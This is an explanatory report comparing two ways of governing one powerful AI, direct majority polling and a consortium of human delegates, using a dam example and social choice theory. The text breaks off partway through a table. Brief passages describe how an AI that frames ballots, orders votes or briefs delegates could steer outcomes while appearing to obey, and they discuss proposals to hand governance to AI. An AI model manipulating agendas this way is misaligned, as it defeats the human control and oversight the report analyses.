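# Governing a Powerful AI: Majority Polling Compared with a Human-Run Consortium

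## What are the two designs, and how do they differ?

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the rules and institutions through which people decide what AI systems may do. Most of the field deals with many systems with ordinary uses, made by competing companies. A narrower problem arises if one system becomes so capable that the instructions people give it shape everyone's life, for example because it runs the power grids or allocates scarce medicines. People with conflicting interests will want it to do different things, so they need a procedure for combining their wishes into one instruction.

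In the polling design, the AI asks everyone what it should do and carries out the option most people choose. In the consortium design, appointed or elected human delegates, usually representing several states, decide what the AI may do.

To compare the designs, suppose a river runs through five countries with a combined population of 100 million. A dam would give most of these people cheaper electricity but flood a valley where 40,000 people live. The AI can design the dam, order the materials and direct the machines. Should it build the dam?

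### The polling design

1. Someone frames a question and lists the possible answers.
2. The AI puts the question to everyone.
3. The AI, or a body that checks its work, counts the votes.
4. The AI carries out the winning option.

Whoever takes the first step holds agenda power, the power to choose which questions people vote on, how they are worded and in what order they appear. "Should the AI build the dam?" and "Should the AI flood the valley to build a dam?" may draw different answers, and people cannot vote for a wind farm if nobody lists it as an option. Lazar and Pascal (2023) likewise argue in *AGI and Democracy* that a company inviting public comment on its AI already controls the agenda and dictates where input is welcome. Letting the AI write the questions would only transfer agenda power to the AI.

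A poll also can't settle who should vote in it. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the vote on the dam includes only the five countries or every adult on Earth, most of whom live nowhere near the river.

The valley's inhabitants also make up only 0.04 per cent of the population of the five countries, so the total barely changes even if they all vote no. Their ballots show that they object, but not that they stand to lose their homes while the people who outvote them stand to save a little on electricity.

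The steps also look simpler for one dam than they would for a system in constant use. An AI that runs power grids would make more choices in an hour than any public could vote on in a year. A workable version therefore needs a rule about which choices go to a poll, and the AI decides the rest by interpreting earlier results. This gives the AI a lot of discretion, even though the design's appeal is that it asks people directly.

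### The consortium design

1. The members, usually states, agree a charter that sets out what the consortium may decide and how it votes.
2. Each member appoints or elects delegates, the people who will speak and vote on its behalf.
3. The delegates debate proposals and vote on them under the charter's rules.
4. The consortium instructs the AI.
5. A member that dislikes the result may dismiss its delegates or, if the charter allows, withdraw.

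Much depends on the voting rule. With five members and one vote each, a simple majority needs three votes. A supermajority rule requires more, such as four of the five. A veto lets one member block a decision alone, and a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. Each stricter rule makes the dam harder to approve, which helps the people in the valley. But stricter rules protect the status quo, so they could hurt the same people if the proposal were to repair an old dam upstream before it burst.

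The consortium's chair also has agenda power, because the chair decides which proposals reach a vote. But delegates are in the same room as the chair and can object to the wording, offer an amendment or ask for more evidence before they commit.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described something close to this arrangement. In a September 2026 CBS interview, quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He was open to "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democratically elected governments, and thought it would take years to build. More detailed plans for such bodies differ a great deal in whom they admit.

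A body that can only give advice does not qualify as a consortium. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has described an ethics board that Google set up with nine independent members. They had no legal power to block a technology, and they depended on what the company chose to show them. After protests over the appointment of a conservative member, members resigned and the board ended within about a week. In the polling design, the public's answer must also be binding. Lazar and Pascal write that democratic inputs "are not the same as democratic control", and a company that surveys the public but decides for itself whether to act on the answer has only consulted the public.

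The designs differ most clearly in what happens before and after the vote. Delegates can bargain, so the country that contains the valley might accept the dam in return for new houses and a share of the revenue. A yes-or-no ballot can't include that offer unless someone thought of it beforehand. Delegates also hold office, so they can be questioned and, if necessary, removed. After a poll, the only remedy is another poll, which whoever controls the agenda must agree to run.

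The drawback of the consortium is that people have less direct influence. A family in the valley has a vote in the polling design, however little weight it carries, but in the consortium it must rely on its government to represent it, and that government may not care about the valley.

### Majority rule and democratic process

Calling the polling design democratic confuses majority rule, a way of counting votes, with democracy, a way of governing. Under majority rule, the option that gets more than half the votes wins when there are two options. A democratic process also gives people equal votes, but it includes open agenda-setting, debate, rights, courts and the power to remove office-holders as well. The polling design as described includes only the equal votes, though a designer could add some of the other features.

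Lazar and Manuali (2024) observe in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that democratic deliberation and decision-making involve language at several distinct stages. A language model could therefore help at one stage, by summarising what people have said, without being fit to take over the others. A fast and accurate poll improves the count, but by itself it doesn't help people work out what to count.

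Andy Masley's essay *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* gives an example of what the count leaves out. In a small town, 80 per cent of the people are Catholic and 10 per cent are Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If the town votes on every new building, the mosque will probably lose, since most voters think it teaches a false religion. Masley uses the term "homogenizing democracy" for a system like this, where the majority's view of the good life becomes everybody's. He contrasts it with "pluralist democracy", in which people control how they are governed but norms and veto points stop them from imposing one ethical or religious vision on each other.

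The mosque example is an argument against deciding private matters by bare majority vote, not against public votes in general. Masley thinks deliberation is a good model for specific government decisions but objects when it spreads into everyday life. The dam is clearly a government decision. A consortium could forbid the mosque just as easily if its delegates wanted to and its charter didn't prevent it. So the example is at least as relevant to what either design should be allowed to decide as it is to the choice between them.

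A consortium may itself use majority rule. Suppose the five river states decide by simple majority, with one vote per state regardless of population, and the three smallest have 30 million of the 100 million inhabitants. Their delegates can approve a dam against the wishes of governments that represent the other 70 million.

How the member governments are chosen also matters. If a government holds no real elections, its delegate answers to a ruler and perhaps a few allies. A consortium of such governments would be a group of rulers, even if it followed its charter carefully, so the phrase "democratically elected" matters a great deal in Amodei's proposal. Companies raise a similar concern about representation. A board of directors is a little like a consortium, since it is a small group of humans who deliberate, vote and can lose their seats. Lazar and Pascal deny that such a board can adequately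 represent the societies that advanced AI would transform, and they expect investors to set its agenda with their billions, whatever the corporate structure.

### What people mean by democratic AI

The phrase "democratizing AI" adds to the confusion because it covers several aims that have little to do with one another. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI*, a summary of a post by the researcher Elizabeth Seger, lists four: wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider sharing of its benefits, and democratic governance of decisions about it. A company could do well on the first three while a few executives made every important decision. Both designs concern the fourth aim, governance. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI cannot be democratized effectively without democratic governance, and that such governance is most valuable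 for decisions that affect a whole society.

The writer Michael Dickens briefly distinguishes two ways of governing a single dominant AI in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities.) The AI might answer to a democratic government, or people might vote directly on its actions. Both could be called democratic control, but citizens choose the people who instruct the AI under the first design and instruct it themselves under the second. Dickens uses "democratizing" to mean giving many people access to their own AI.

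An AI whose actions people vote on is almost exactly the polling design. An AI under a democratic government is similar to the consortium design, but a consortium usually includes several governments, which may not all be democratic.

Dickens has little enthusiasm for either design. He agrees with Masley that forcing everyone to do what the majority wants is bad, and says this is why he put civil liberties in his title. He would prefer a treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. He argues that once superintelligence exists, people will keep their civil liberties only if its controllers allow it. This worry applies to both designs, since the controllers could be a voting public or a council of delegates.

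### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should give up some of these decisions altogether. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that a view common inside Anthropic favoured handing some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mills relied on unnamed sources for this claim but also cited Amodei's public remarks. In February Amodei had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both spoken in favour of human control. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control too, and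 that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a ruler might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but had mixed views on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks in his reply (2026, *Anthropic chief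 denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). On 5 December, Williams argued that it was still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover (2026, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*).

Governing is hard to separate from completing a task. Deciding how much water to release from a dam each morning is a task, but in a dry year it also determines which farms fail. Lazar and Pascal expected a similar shift, from an AI that executes tasks well to one that selects them, and then to one that sets a society's priorities.

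Hardly anyone in the exchange explicitly defended a handover. Dean Ball of OpenAI had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry treats control by AI as inevitable without agreeing that it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On 30 November, OpenAI published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*.

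But "people" can exercise control through a ballot or through representatives, and the slogan fits both. When the participants get specific, they name different procedures. Amodei spoke of joint governance by elected governments. Lovely, a journalist and a critic of the companies, asked him whether any public would allow AI to improve itself if the decision went to a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. Lovely's question is about whether to build such an AI at all, which comes before the question of how to instruct one.

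### Three tests and an assumption

Three tests help in choosing between the designs: accountability, protection of minorities, and how each design fails. Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to disclose and explain its acts to a body that can impose consequences. In the dam case, it matters whether the people of the valley can find out why the AI flooded their homes, and whether anyone faces consequences for a bad decision. Protection of minorities concerns groups like the valley's residents, and above all persistent minorities, which lose nearly every vote. The third test covers who could capture each design, what could stop it from working, and how much damage would follow before anyone could correct it.

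When comparing the two designs on accountability and the protection of minorities, this report assumes that the AI follows its instructions faithfully, though nobody has shown how to guarantee this. The assumption is useful because the choice between a poll and a council would be pointless if the AI ignored its instructions. It also helps show that, as Dickens stresses, serious dangers remain even when the AI obeys. For example, a faithful AI will flood the valley if the winning side tells it to. The report drops the assumption when discussing how the designs could fail, because an AI that words the ballot or briefs the delegates could steer either design while appearing to obey it.

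## Why should a majority decide?

The polling design makes every decision by majority rule, and a consortium may use it too. Political theorists have argued that majority rule is even-handed, satisfies more people than other rules, tends to find the right answer, and gives people an equal say. Each argument rests on its own assumptions, and some of those assumptions fail when people disagree because their interests differ.

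### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: any set of ballots produces exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
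- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the opposite option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if option A is level or ahead and one voter moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins.

The lecture notes *May's Theorem* illustrate the proof with seven voters, of whom three prefer A, three prefer B and one has no preference. Suppose a rule picks A. If the six voters with a preference all switch sides, neutrality requires B to win. But each option still has three votes, and only the names on the ballots have changed, so anonymity requires A to win again. No rule can do both, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If the seventh voter then comes to prefer A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A still wins if more voters move to its side. The same reasoning applies to B, so the option with more votes always wins.

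*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009) gives examples of rules that each break just one condition. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority for one option but not the other breaks neutrality. Declaring a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because one more vote for an option usually doesn't break the tie.

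The polling design meets May's conditions better than most consortiums do. Giving each state one vote violates anonymity among the people the states represent, because the result can change if a person in a small state and a person in a large one swap opinions. Requiring a supermajority for new dams violates neutrality.

But it isn't obvious that a rule for deciding about the dam should meet all four conditions. Neutrality treats flooding the valley and leaving it alone equally, although the AI could still build the dam next year and could hardly restore a drowned village. Anonymity counts a farmer's vote to keep her house the same as a tenant's vote for a slightly lower bill. May proved what follows from the conditions, not that we should accept them. His result also covers only two options. With three or more, other rules can meet similar conditions, and majorities can contradict one another.

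### Getting one's way most often

Another argument is about choosing a voting rule before anyone knows what will come up for a vote. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked which rule a committee member should choose if she wants to get her way as often as possible. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, that members decide independently, and that every issue matters equally to everyone.

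In a committee of five, a member gets what she wants 11 times in 16 under majority rule, or about 69 per cent of the time. Requiring four votes lowers this to about 63 per cent, and requiring unanimity to 53 per cent. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) generalised Rae's result by proving that simple majority rule is the unique best rule under these assumptions.

Part of the result holds without independence. On any single vote, majority rule puts more people on the winning side than on the losing side, so no other rule can satisfy more of them. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) states the general version, which is that majority rule maximises voters' average chance of getting the result they want, whatever the pattern of preferences.

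That average can hide large differences between voters. Suppose 60 per cent of a country always votes one way and 40 per cent always votes the other. The average chance of winning is 60 per cent, but the larger group always wins and the smaller group never does. Rae noticed a milder form of the problem. If three members of his committee of five agree to settle matters among themselves and then vote together, each of them gets their way 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The other two members no longer affect the outcome, so each gets what they want half the time, by luck.

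The argument is also weaker when many people vote. If 100 million people voted independently and each was equally likely to say yes or no, a voter's chance of being on the winning side would be about 50.004 per cent. Under Rae's own assumptions, a poll of everyone in the five river countries would barely beat a coin toss. A poll does much better when opinion leans clearly one way, but then it matters a great deal whether the same people lose each time.

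The assumption of equal stakes is a bigger problem in the dam example. Rae left out the intensity of voters' preferences because he thought the problem theoretically intractable. Nakada and colleagues describe a later extension by Marc Fleurbaey, in which each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. With these weights, majority rule maximises the total benefit. Suppose everyone outside the valley would gain 20 dollars from the dam. A weighted vote would stop it if the valley's 40,000 inhabitants stood to lose more than about 50,000 dollars each, which is quite possible if they are losing their homes.

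Somebody would have to find out the stakes, though, and voters have reason to exaggerate them. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, proved that if a rule treats voters alike and nobody can gain by lying, it can respond only to how many people are on each side, not to how strongly they feel. Among such rules, majority rule is often the best choice for everyone beforehand, for instance when people's preferences are independent. But it can be worse than a rule that tosses a coin unless one side has a large enough majority.

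This happens when people in the minority tend to have more at stake. Suppose two of three people prefer an option that would gain them 1 each but leave the third person worse off by 3. Majority rule makes the group worse off by 1 overall, while a coin toss halves the expected loss. Always siding with the lone voter would be better still, but people would then start voting for the option they didn't want. None of this would save the valley, because its opponents would meet any threshold short of near unanimity.

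### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, defended majority rule by arguing that majorities are likely to be right. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has a 55 per cent chance of picking it. With 101 voters, the majority picks it about 84 per cent of the time, and with 1,001 voters, more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, so the voters' slight tendency to choose correctly usually decides the result.

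The effect is just as strong in reverse. If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 16 per cent of the time, and one among 1,001 people is almost never right. *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls this the theorem's "dark side". Even with competent voters, it is easy to overstate how quickly a majority becomes more accurate as voters are added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives 99.97 per cent for 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, but the standard binomial calculation gives about 97.7 per cent.

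Critics most often attack the assumption that voters judge independently, since voters read the same news and try to persuade each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe a model in which voters sometimes follow an opinion leader who is no more reliable than they are. If everyone is right 55 per cent of the time, adding voters no longer makes the majority almost certain to be right once each voter has more than about a 9 per cent chance of copying the leader. A very large electorate is then almost sure to be wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so 100 million people are about as reliable as one. If people ask the AI for advice before they answer its poll, the AI could become that leader, even if it is honest.

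AI systems that vote have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined panels of nine language models that judged answers by majority vote. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

Dietrich and Spiekermann think that voters can go wrong together even if they don't copy each other, because they share evidence. Across all the questions people might vote on, each voter is plausibly right more often than not, but the shared evidence means their errors aren't independent. On a single question, with the shared evidence held fixed, their votes are plausibly independent, but we can't assume that each voter is likely to be right, because the evidence may be misleading. For example, if an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer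 in a security video, adding more jurors would not help him.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge electorates are not infallible, but that larger groups still do better than smaller ones if voters face easy questions more often than misleading ones. This gives the polling design an advantage over the consortium's five delegates. But they also expect deliberation to make voters more competent by spreading information, and the delegates have more opportunity to deliberate.

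The jury theorem assumes that the question has a right answer. "Will the dam survive an earthquake?" has one, but "Should the AI flood the valley so that everyone else can save on electricity?" may not, at least if people vote according to their interests. A city tenant can be right that the dam would benefit her while a farmer is right that it would ruin him, so neither has made a mistake for the other votes to cancel out. The count then shows only how many people would benefit and how many would be harmed, and the theorem gives no reason to let the larger group win.

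One could reply that people should vote on what is just, not on what suits them, and that justice has a right answer. The theorem might then apply, but its assumptions would be hard to meet, since millions of people who would save money on the dam have the same reason to find it just. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorem would also imply, oddly, that the minority should conclude it was wrong, because the majority was almost certainly right. The farmer would have to accept the flooding and also believe that he had been mistaken to object.

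### An equal say

Arguments from equality deal better with conflicts of interest because they start with people who disagree but must still share a decision. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who insists on having their own way is in effect claiming to be dictator over everyone's shared life. These claims can't all succeed, so an equal vote is a fair compromise. Jeremy Waldron likewise sees voting as a way to respect each person's view when people disagree about what to do. But people may also disagree about whether to vote, and it isn't clear what procedure could settle that disagreement without starting another.

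Thomas Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, bases democracy on what he calls public equality, the principle that people should be able to see that others are treating them as equals. Everyone is biased and often misunderstands other people's interests, so a ruler's assurance that she has weighed those interests fairly isn't enough. But people can check for themselves whether they have an equal say.

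Christiano uses the same principle to limit what a majority may do. A majority can't claim the authority of public equality while it removes some people's basic rights. It also lacks full authority over a persistent minority, because a group that always loses can see that its interests are repeatedly put second. Losing the vote on the dam wouldn't by itself make the valley's inhabitants a persistent minority. But if they also lost every later vote on roads, schools and compensation, Christiano's argument would count against the poll.

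In Niko Kolodny's version, people can't relate to each other as equals if some of them have much more control over the use of force, which is "the power that usually determines the distribution of other powers". Whoever instructs an AI that runs the power grids and allocates medicine would have this kind of power, even if nobody was armed. This is a strong objection to a small group of delegates whom nobody can remove. It is a weaker objection to delegates who answer to voters, though they would still have far more power than the people they represent.

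Equality alone isn't a reason to prefer majority rule, however. The AI could pick one ballot at random and carry out the choice marked on it. Everyone would have an equal chance to decide, and the valley's residents would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of stopping the dam. Most people would find it absurd to decide about a dam this way, but explaining why requires a further argument, such as Rae's point that majority rule leaves fewer people disappointed.

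### Rule by the knowledgeable

Plato objected to democracy because he thought most people lacked the knowledge to govern well. John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which every rational adult would have at least one vote, but better-educated people would have more. More recently, Jason Brennan has argued that because voters impose their decisions on other people, those people are entitled to competent decision-makers, much as a defendant is entitled to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

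The complaint about voters' knowledge is partly justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a widely accepted estimate that an American voter has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. Someone with so little influence has little reason to spend a weekend reading about dam safety. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick see this as a reason to prefer elected representatives. A representative is far more likely to cast the deciding vote and can lose office for a bad one, so she has more reason to take care. Their argument supports a consortium, provided that voters can judge the candidates and remove members.

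David Estlund accepts that some people may know better than others but denies that this gives them a right to rule. A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient without having the right to force it on him. Estlund argues that political power must be justified in a way all reasonable citizens could accept, and reasonable citizens disagree about who the experts are. He adds that any test of expertise will probably favour certain social groups, whose biases could outweigh their knowledge. If only engineers and economists voted on the dam, for example, most of the voters might live in the cities that wanted the electricity.

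Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. He argues that a democratic procedure has authority only if it does better than choosing at random, and better than any other procedure that reasonable citizens could accept.

Estlund's reply is even more important if the AI knows more than any human expert. The argument for epistocracy would then support letting the AI decide for itself, the kind of handover the company leaders argued about in November 2026. If he is right, the AI's superior knowledge would be a good reason to ask its advice but would not entitle it to govern.

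### Which arguments carry over to AI?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether the people an AI affects or experts should choose the values it follows. They find that arguments that democracy produces better results need more work than their supporters usually admit. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but they sometimes seem to vote against those interests. The jury theorem may support leaving the choice to experts, because it also applies to a panel of experts, who could be more competent voters. And people who favour democracy because nobody knows whether moral questions have right answers can't easily use a theorem that assumes they do.

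An argument from coercion seems more promising to Steingrüber and Baum. If someone's AI assistant refuses to buy meat, the people who chose its values may be restricting her freedom. But they aren't coercing her if she can easily use another assistant or go to the butcher herself. Steingrüber and Baum therefore suggest that experts could avoid the coercion objection if people could choose among several AIs with different values.

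That solution is unavailable when a single AI shapes everyone's life. Nobody in the valley can switch to an AI that leaves the river alone. So the coercion argument for giving people a say is stronger here than for the assistants in Steingrüber and Baum's examples. But it doesn't show that a majority should decide, because the farmer who loses the vote is still coerced.

Steingrüber and Baum also point out that a democratic procedure needs its own justification, because some people might reasonably reject the rules of the vote, and the vote can't justify those rules to them. But if the AI did only what everyone could accept, it might have hardly any instructions to follow. They favour combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

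Evidence about how democracies perform applies less directly to a poll. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians who face elections and critical newspapers have a reason to respond to the poor. African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. In both cases, voters put pressure on office-holders. An AI that carries out poll results has no office to lose, so the evidence supports a consortium of elected governments at least as well as it supports a poll.

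### Who counts as everyone?

All these arguments assume that someone has already decided who may take part, a question political theorists call the boundary problem. *Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, divides the problem into three questions: how many of a community's members to include, whether to include some outsiders, and where the community begins and ends.

Children are members of the five river countries and would live with the dam longer than anyone else, but most voting rules exclude them. People who aren't born yet can't vote. The AI could predict their answers, but then it would be counting its own guesses. Animals in the valley would drown or lose their habitat, and only humans could speak for them.

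If some AI systems turned out to have interests that deserved a vote, a majority poll would need a rule for counting copies. A company could run a million copies of one system before the poll closed, so giving each copy a vote could let whoever owned the most computers decide the result. Giving all the copies a single vote would prevent this, but someone would have to justify counting a million minds as one.

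A common proposal is to include everyone a decision affects. But the philosopher Robert Goodin notes that this could include almost anyone. Someone who buys a chocolate bar could have sent the money to a poor family abroad, so the purchase arguably affects that family. Arash Abizadeh's narrower proposal would include only people a decision coerces or places under a duty. That would leave out a sixth country downstream if the dam reduced its water supply without placing its people under any law. But people can have a say without a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of acid rain, over which Canada can negotiate with the United States even though Canadians don't vote in American elections. The sixth country could likewise bargain with a consortium.

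Before people could vote on who belongs, someone would have to choose the voters for that vote. Suppose the sixth country has 30 million people, all of whom want to take part in the decision about the dam. Among the 100 million people in the original five countries, 45 million would admit them and 55 million would not. The sixth country is refused by 55 million to 45 million if only the original five vote, but admitted by 75 million to 55 million if all six do. Both results follow majority rule, and they differ only because of who was allowed to vote.

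A consortium has the same problem, because its founding states choose themselves, but it has more ways to reduce it. Its charter could let new members join later, or provide for a delegate to represent children and future generations. Someone would still have to appoint that delegate, and the people she represented couldn't dismiss her.

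## Is there a majority will when there are more than two options?

Suppose the five river countries have agreed on who can vote. May's theorem supports majority rule when the choice is between the dam and no dam, but the AI could also build a wind farm or a solar plant. With three or more options, the question of what the majority wants may have several plausible answers, or none.

The polling design carries out the option most people choose. Voting theorists call this plurality rule, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates its main weakness. Applied to the river, it runs as follows:

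- 34 per cent of voters rank the dam first, the wind farm second and the solar plant third.
- 33 per cent rank the wind farm first, the solar plant second and the dam third.
- 33 per cent rank the solar plant first, the wind farm second and the dam third.

The dam wins the poll with 34 per cent, although 66 per cent of voters like it least. If people voted on two options at a time, the wind farm would beat the dam by 66 to 34 and the solar plant by 67 to 33. An option that beats every other in these pairwise votes is called a Condorcet winner. The AI could compare the options in pairs and carry out the Condorcet winner, but sometimes there isn't one.

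### A majority cycle

Suppose the AI has to divide 100 units of electricity among three voting blocs of equal size, North, Centre and South. Each bloc wants as much as it can get, and there are three proposals.

| Proposal | North | Centre | South | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 | Y, because Centre and South gain |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 | Z, because North and South gain |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 | X, because North and Centre gain |

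Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z, each time by two blocs to one. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. The majority's preferences are circular even though each bloc's preferences are consistent.

A fairer proposal wouldn't solve the problem. In any division, at least one bloc gets something. If someone proposes splitting that bloc's share between the other two, both will vote for the change. Even an equal split loses to X, since North and Centre would each get 50 units under X instead of 33.

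The order of the votes therefore decides the result. Suppose two proposals face each other first, and the winner then faces the third. If X meets Y first, Y wins and then loses to Z. If Y meets Z first, Z wins and then loses to X. If X meets Z first, X wins and then loses to Y. The proposal that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome.

Voters might anticipate this. In the vote between X and Y, they could work out that Y would then lose to Z, while X would beat Z. The first vote is then in effect a choice between Z and X, and North and Centre will make sure that X wins. But this only changes which order produces which result. Someone who knew that the voters were looking ahead could still make any of the three proposals win by choosing the order.

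### How far agenda power reaches

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that this power can extend far beyond three proposals. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, considered options that differ in several respects at once, as budgets do. He proved that a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The chain can even end at an option that is worse for everyone than the one they started with. For example, suppose the blocs begin with a nearly equal division:

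1. (33, 33, 34) loses to (50, 0, 50), because North and South gain.
2. (50, 0, 50) loses to (10, 10, 80), because Centre and South gain.
3. (10, 10, 80) loses to (20, 20, 20), because North and Centre gain.

Three proposals each pass by two to one, with no cheating. After the three votes, every bloc has less electricity than before and 40 units go to waste.

In practice, an agenda-setter would find it harder to lead voters so far astray. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a series of votes towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably produce fairly central results. Voters would also become suspicious if someone proposed wasting 40 units.

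Cost is another limit, since no government can afford to hold a dozen referendums on one question in a month. The polling design removes this limit if the AI can poll everyone in an afternoon. An AI that could predict people's votes could also calculate which series of questions would lead to a result chosen by the AI or by whoever instructs it.

### Arrow's theorem

Cycles might seem to be a defect of voting on pairs that a better method could fix. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is more general. Instead of testing methods one by one, he asked whether any method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking could meet certain conditions. In their modern form there are five:

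- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people submit.
- Social ordering: the result is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

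Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering.

One way to prove the theorem is to start with a group that always gets its way and show that part of the group must also always get its way. Call a group decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. The whole population is decisive, by the weak Pareto condition. Now divide a decisive group into two parts, and suppose people have these rankings:

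- First part: dam, wind farm, nothing.
- Second part: wind farm, nothing, dam.
- Everyone else: nothing, dam, wind farm.

Both parts of the group prefer the wind farm to nothing, so the collective ranking must put the wind farm above nothing. If it puts the dam level with the wind farm or above it, then the dam is also above nothing, which only the first part of the group wanted. If it puts the dam below the wind farm, then it follows the preference of the second part alone, because nobody else prefers the wind farm to the dam.

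Either way, a smaller group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair of options. By independence, the group would prevail on that pair whatever people thought of the third option.

The smaller group's power then extends to other pairs of options. Suppose the group can always get the dam ranked above building nothing, and everyone prefers building nothing to a coal plant. The collective ranking must put the dam above building nothing and building nothing above the coal plant, so it must put the dam above the coal plant, even if everyone outside the group prefers coal to the dam. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes the smaller group decisive. Dividing the group repeatedly eventually leaves one person, the dictator that the last condition forbids.

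The theorem doesn't show that every voting method is equally bad, since some of its conditions may be too strict. Independence is the most disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) reports an objection by the political theorist Gerry Mackie, who thinks the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, it was reasonable to ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when ranking George W. Bush against Al Gore. But independence also requires the method to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

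### Strategic voting

The Borda count, a well-known voting method, violates independence. If there are four options, each voter gives four points to her favourite, three to the next, two to the third and one to the last. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of her ballot, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Her ballot still ranks A above B, but she gets her favourite by pretending to like B less than she does.

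When critics pointed this out to Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, he is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. Two medieval supporters of similar methods, Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting method accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner, and allows at least three different options to win, then either one person dictates the result or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. Switching to another such method therefore wouldn't remove the problem. With only two options, majority rule avoids it, because voting for the option you like less can't help you.

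How much this matters depends on what voters know. To gain by lying, a voter needs a good idea of how everyone else will vote, and even then, under some methods, it is very hard to work out which lie would help. This difficulty gives a poll of 100 million people some protection, though less if voters can ask a capable AI how to vote. The five delegates of a consortium know each other's positions well, so they may have more opportunity to vote strategically than the public does.

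Some strategic voting is also harmless. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees give the example of Nader's supporters in 2000 who voted for Gore because Nader was unlikely to win. They did prefer Gore to Bush, so they were supporting a compromise they could accept.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority votes on connected questions can also contradict each other. Suppose three voters agree that the AI should build the dam if and only if it is both safe and useful.

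| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Should the AI build it? |
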